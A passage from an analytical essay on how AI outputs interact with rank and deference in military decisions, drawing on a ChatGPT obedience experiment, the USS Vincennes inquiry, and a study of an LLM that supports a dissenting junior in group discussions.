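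An AI may also have some authority of its own. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave each of 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Participants learned that either ChatGPT or another online worker had chosen the rule.

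People obeyed the rule at almost the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or a human (63.9%). The difference of 0.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points. People felt much less close to ChatGPT than to fellow workers (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but they were no more willing to disobey its rule.

The human in this experiment was a stranger with no power over the participants, so the result does not show that an AI has as much authority as a superior. The researchers also presented the rule in both conditions, so people may have obeyed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. If an organisation's approval matters more than the source of an instruction, soldiers may defer to any system their army issues, even before a commander has said anything about it. Testing this would require a condition in which the researchers distanced themselves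 from the rule.

Obeying a rule also differs from accepting a factual claim. The participants could follow the instruction without believing anything false, whereas an officer who accepts a wrong identification misunderstands the situation.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of a crew rejecting a machine's correct identification. The official inquiry supports the narrower claim that the ship's equipment recorded accurate data and people misread or misreported it.

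Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Its findings contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Snopes describes a similar conflict over the aircraft's transponder, which answers radar with an identifying code.

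| | Early account | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| **Height** | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| **Route** | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |
| **Transponder code** | Mode II, as the crew recalled | Mode III on every console, Mode II on none |

The first three early claims are Crowe's, and the last is the crew's. Together they describe something much more like an attacking warplane than an airliner. But the correct data did not directly identify the aircraft as civilian. Military aircraft also use Mode III, so someone had to combine the code with the height, speed and route to identify the aircraft.

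Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaked findings, that sailors under the pressure of combat misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Captain Will Rogers, who ordered the launch of two missiles. The mistake therefore began with subordinates. This differs from the hypothesis, in which a superior accepts a machine's mistake and subordinates hesitate to correct it.

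Rank may have mattered once the captain was acting on the report of an attacker. A sailor who read the console correctly would then have had to contradict both the captain and the colleagues who had briefed him, so the authority gradient could have helped a human error prevail over correct machine data. This could have happened only if someone understood the data and either kept quiet or raised a doubt without changing the captain's mind, not if everyone had the same false picture.

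Even a junior sailor who did not fear the captain might have been too unsure to speak up. If he wrongly called an attacker civilian, he and the rest of the crew might have been killed. The aircraft also did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which the crew took as a sign of hostility. According to Snopes, the ship had called on military and civilian emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner was most likely to answer.

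The Pentagon's response dealt more with displays and stress than with rank. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports plans to modify the screens that show data on approaching targets and to test operators' psychological readiness for combat. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe said that the mistakes were not due to negligence, and the department ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Clearer screens would help people read the data correctly, but would not necessarily help a junior who had done so to persuade a captain.

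### When the superior or the junior knows better

Juniors may challenge endorsed outputs less often because superiors have removed many of the mistakes. Suppose a machine produces 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones. A superior accepts 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted outputs are right, compared with 80% originally. A junior who challenges half of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones would challenge 10% of the unfiltered outputs but only 6% of the accepted ones. The junior would appear more timid after an endorsement, despite being equally willing to challenge a mistake.

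The same superior has rejected eight correct outputs. To get one of them accepted, a junior would have to side with the machine against the superior. A junior who keeps quiet contributes to the error associated with algorithm aversion, not to automation bias. Rank would then reinforce the superior's view of the machine, whether it is too favourable or too harsh. Since the senior officers in Lushenko's surveys trusted AI less than cadets did, juniors may sometimes end up defending a machine to a sceptical commander.

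Juniors may also know the tool better than their superiors do. An operator who works with a system every day may have learned that it confuses two types of vehicle in poor light. If a colonel accepts its output without knowing this, the endorsement adds very little information, and the operator has a specific reason to object. Such knowledge should make it easier to speak up, since the Boston anaesthetists named uncertainty about the problem as one of the main obstacles to doing so. But it may not be enough, because most of the trainees in Sydor and colleagues' study complied with an order they had an explicit reason to refuse.

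A military experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would give junior personnel a mix of right and wrong outputs and teach a random half of the participants about the system's typical faults. Some outputs would come with no endorsement. For others, participants would learn that a superior had accepted the output, either after examining the evidence independently or without looking at it. The researchers would choose the endorsed outputs at random, so that superiors could not filter out the mistakes.

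If juniors treat endorsement as information, they should defer more to a superior who examined the evidence and ignore approval from one who did not. If they fear contradicting a superior, even approval given without checking the evidence should make them challenge the output less often, especially when the superior can see their answers. If they only lack knowledge of the tool, juniors who learned about its faults should catch nearly as many mistakes with an endorsement as without one.

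### AI support for a dissenting junior

Software might also help juniors to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 96 people in South Korea to groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups used an online chat to discuss whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors to prefer a bolder one. Juniors also believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

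Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI regularly questioned the majority's view. In the other half, it did the same but could also reword the junior's private messages and post them as its own. Seniors did not know about the private messages, so they could not tell that some of the AI's objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
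|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychological safety** | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| **Satisfaction with the process** | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections, and one said that this made them feel less alone in disagreeing. They were less satisfied when the AI relayed their messages, although the researchers had designed this to protect them. Juniors watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Hiding who had made an objection also removed any weight it would have had coming from a colleague. With only 12 juniors in each half of the experiment, the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

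The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. This does not measure the effect of rank, because three people who agree would usually outvote a fourth of equal status. A group with one senior and three juniors would be a better test. The seniors' readiness to ignore the AI also shows that people with authority do not automatically accept a machine's advice, at least when it conflicts with their own view.

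Neither option was objectively right, so the experiment cannot show whether AI objections help groups avoid mistakes. Juniors could feel better about a discussion even if the group still chose what the seniors wanted. In a military headquarters, a second AI that routinely questioned endorsed outputs might make it easier for a lieutenant to voice a doubt, or the staff might learn to ignore it, as these seniors did. Researchers would need to test this with cases that have known answers, including some in which the superior was right and the objection was wrong.
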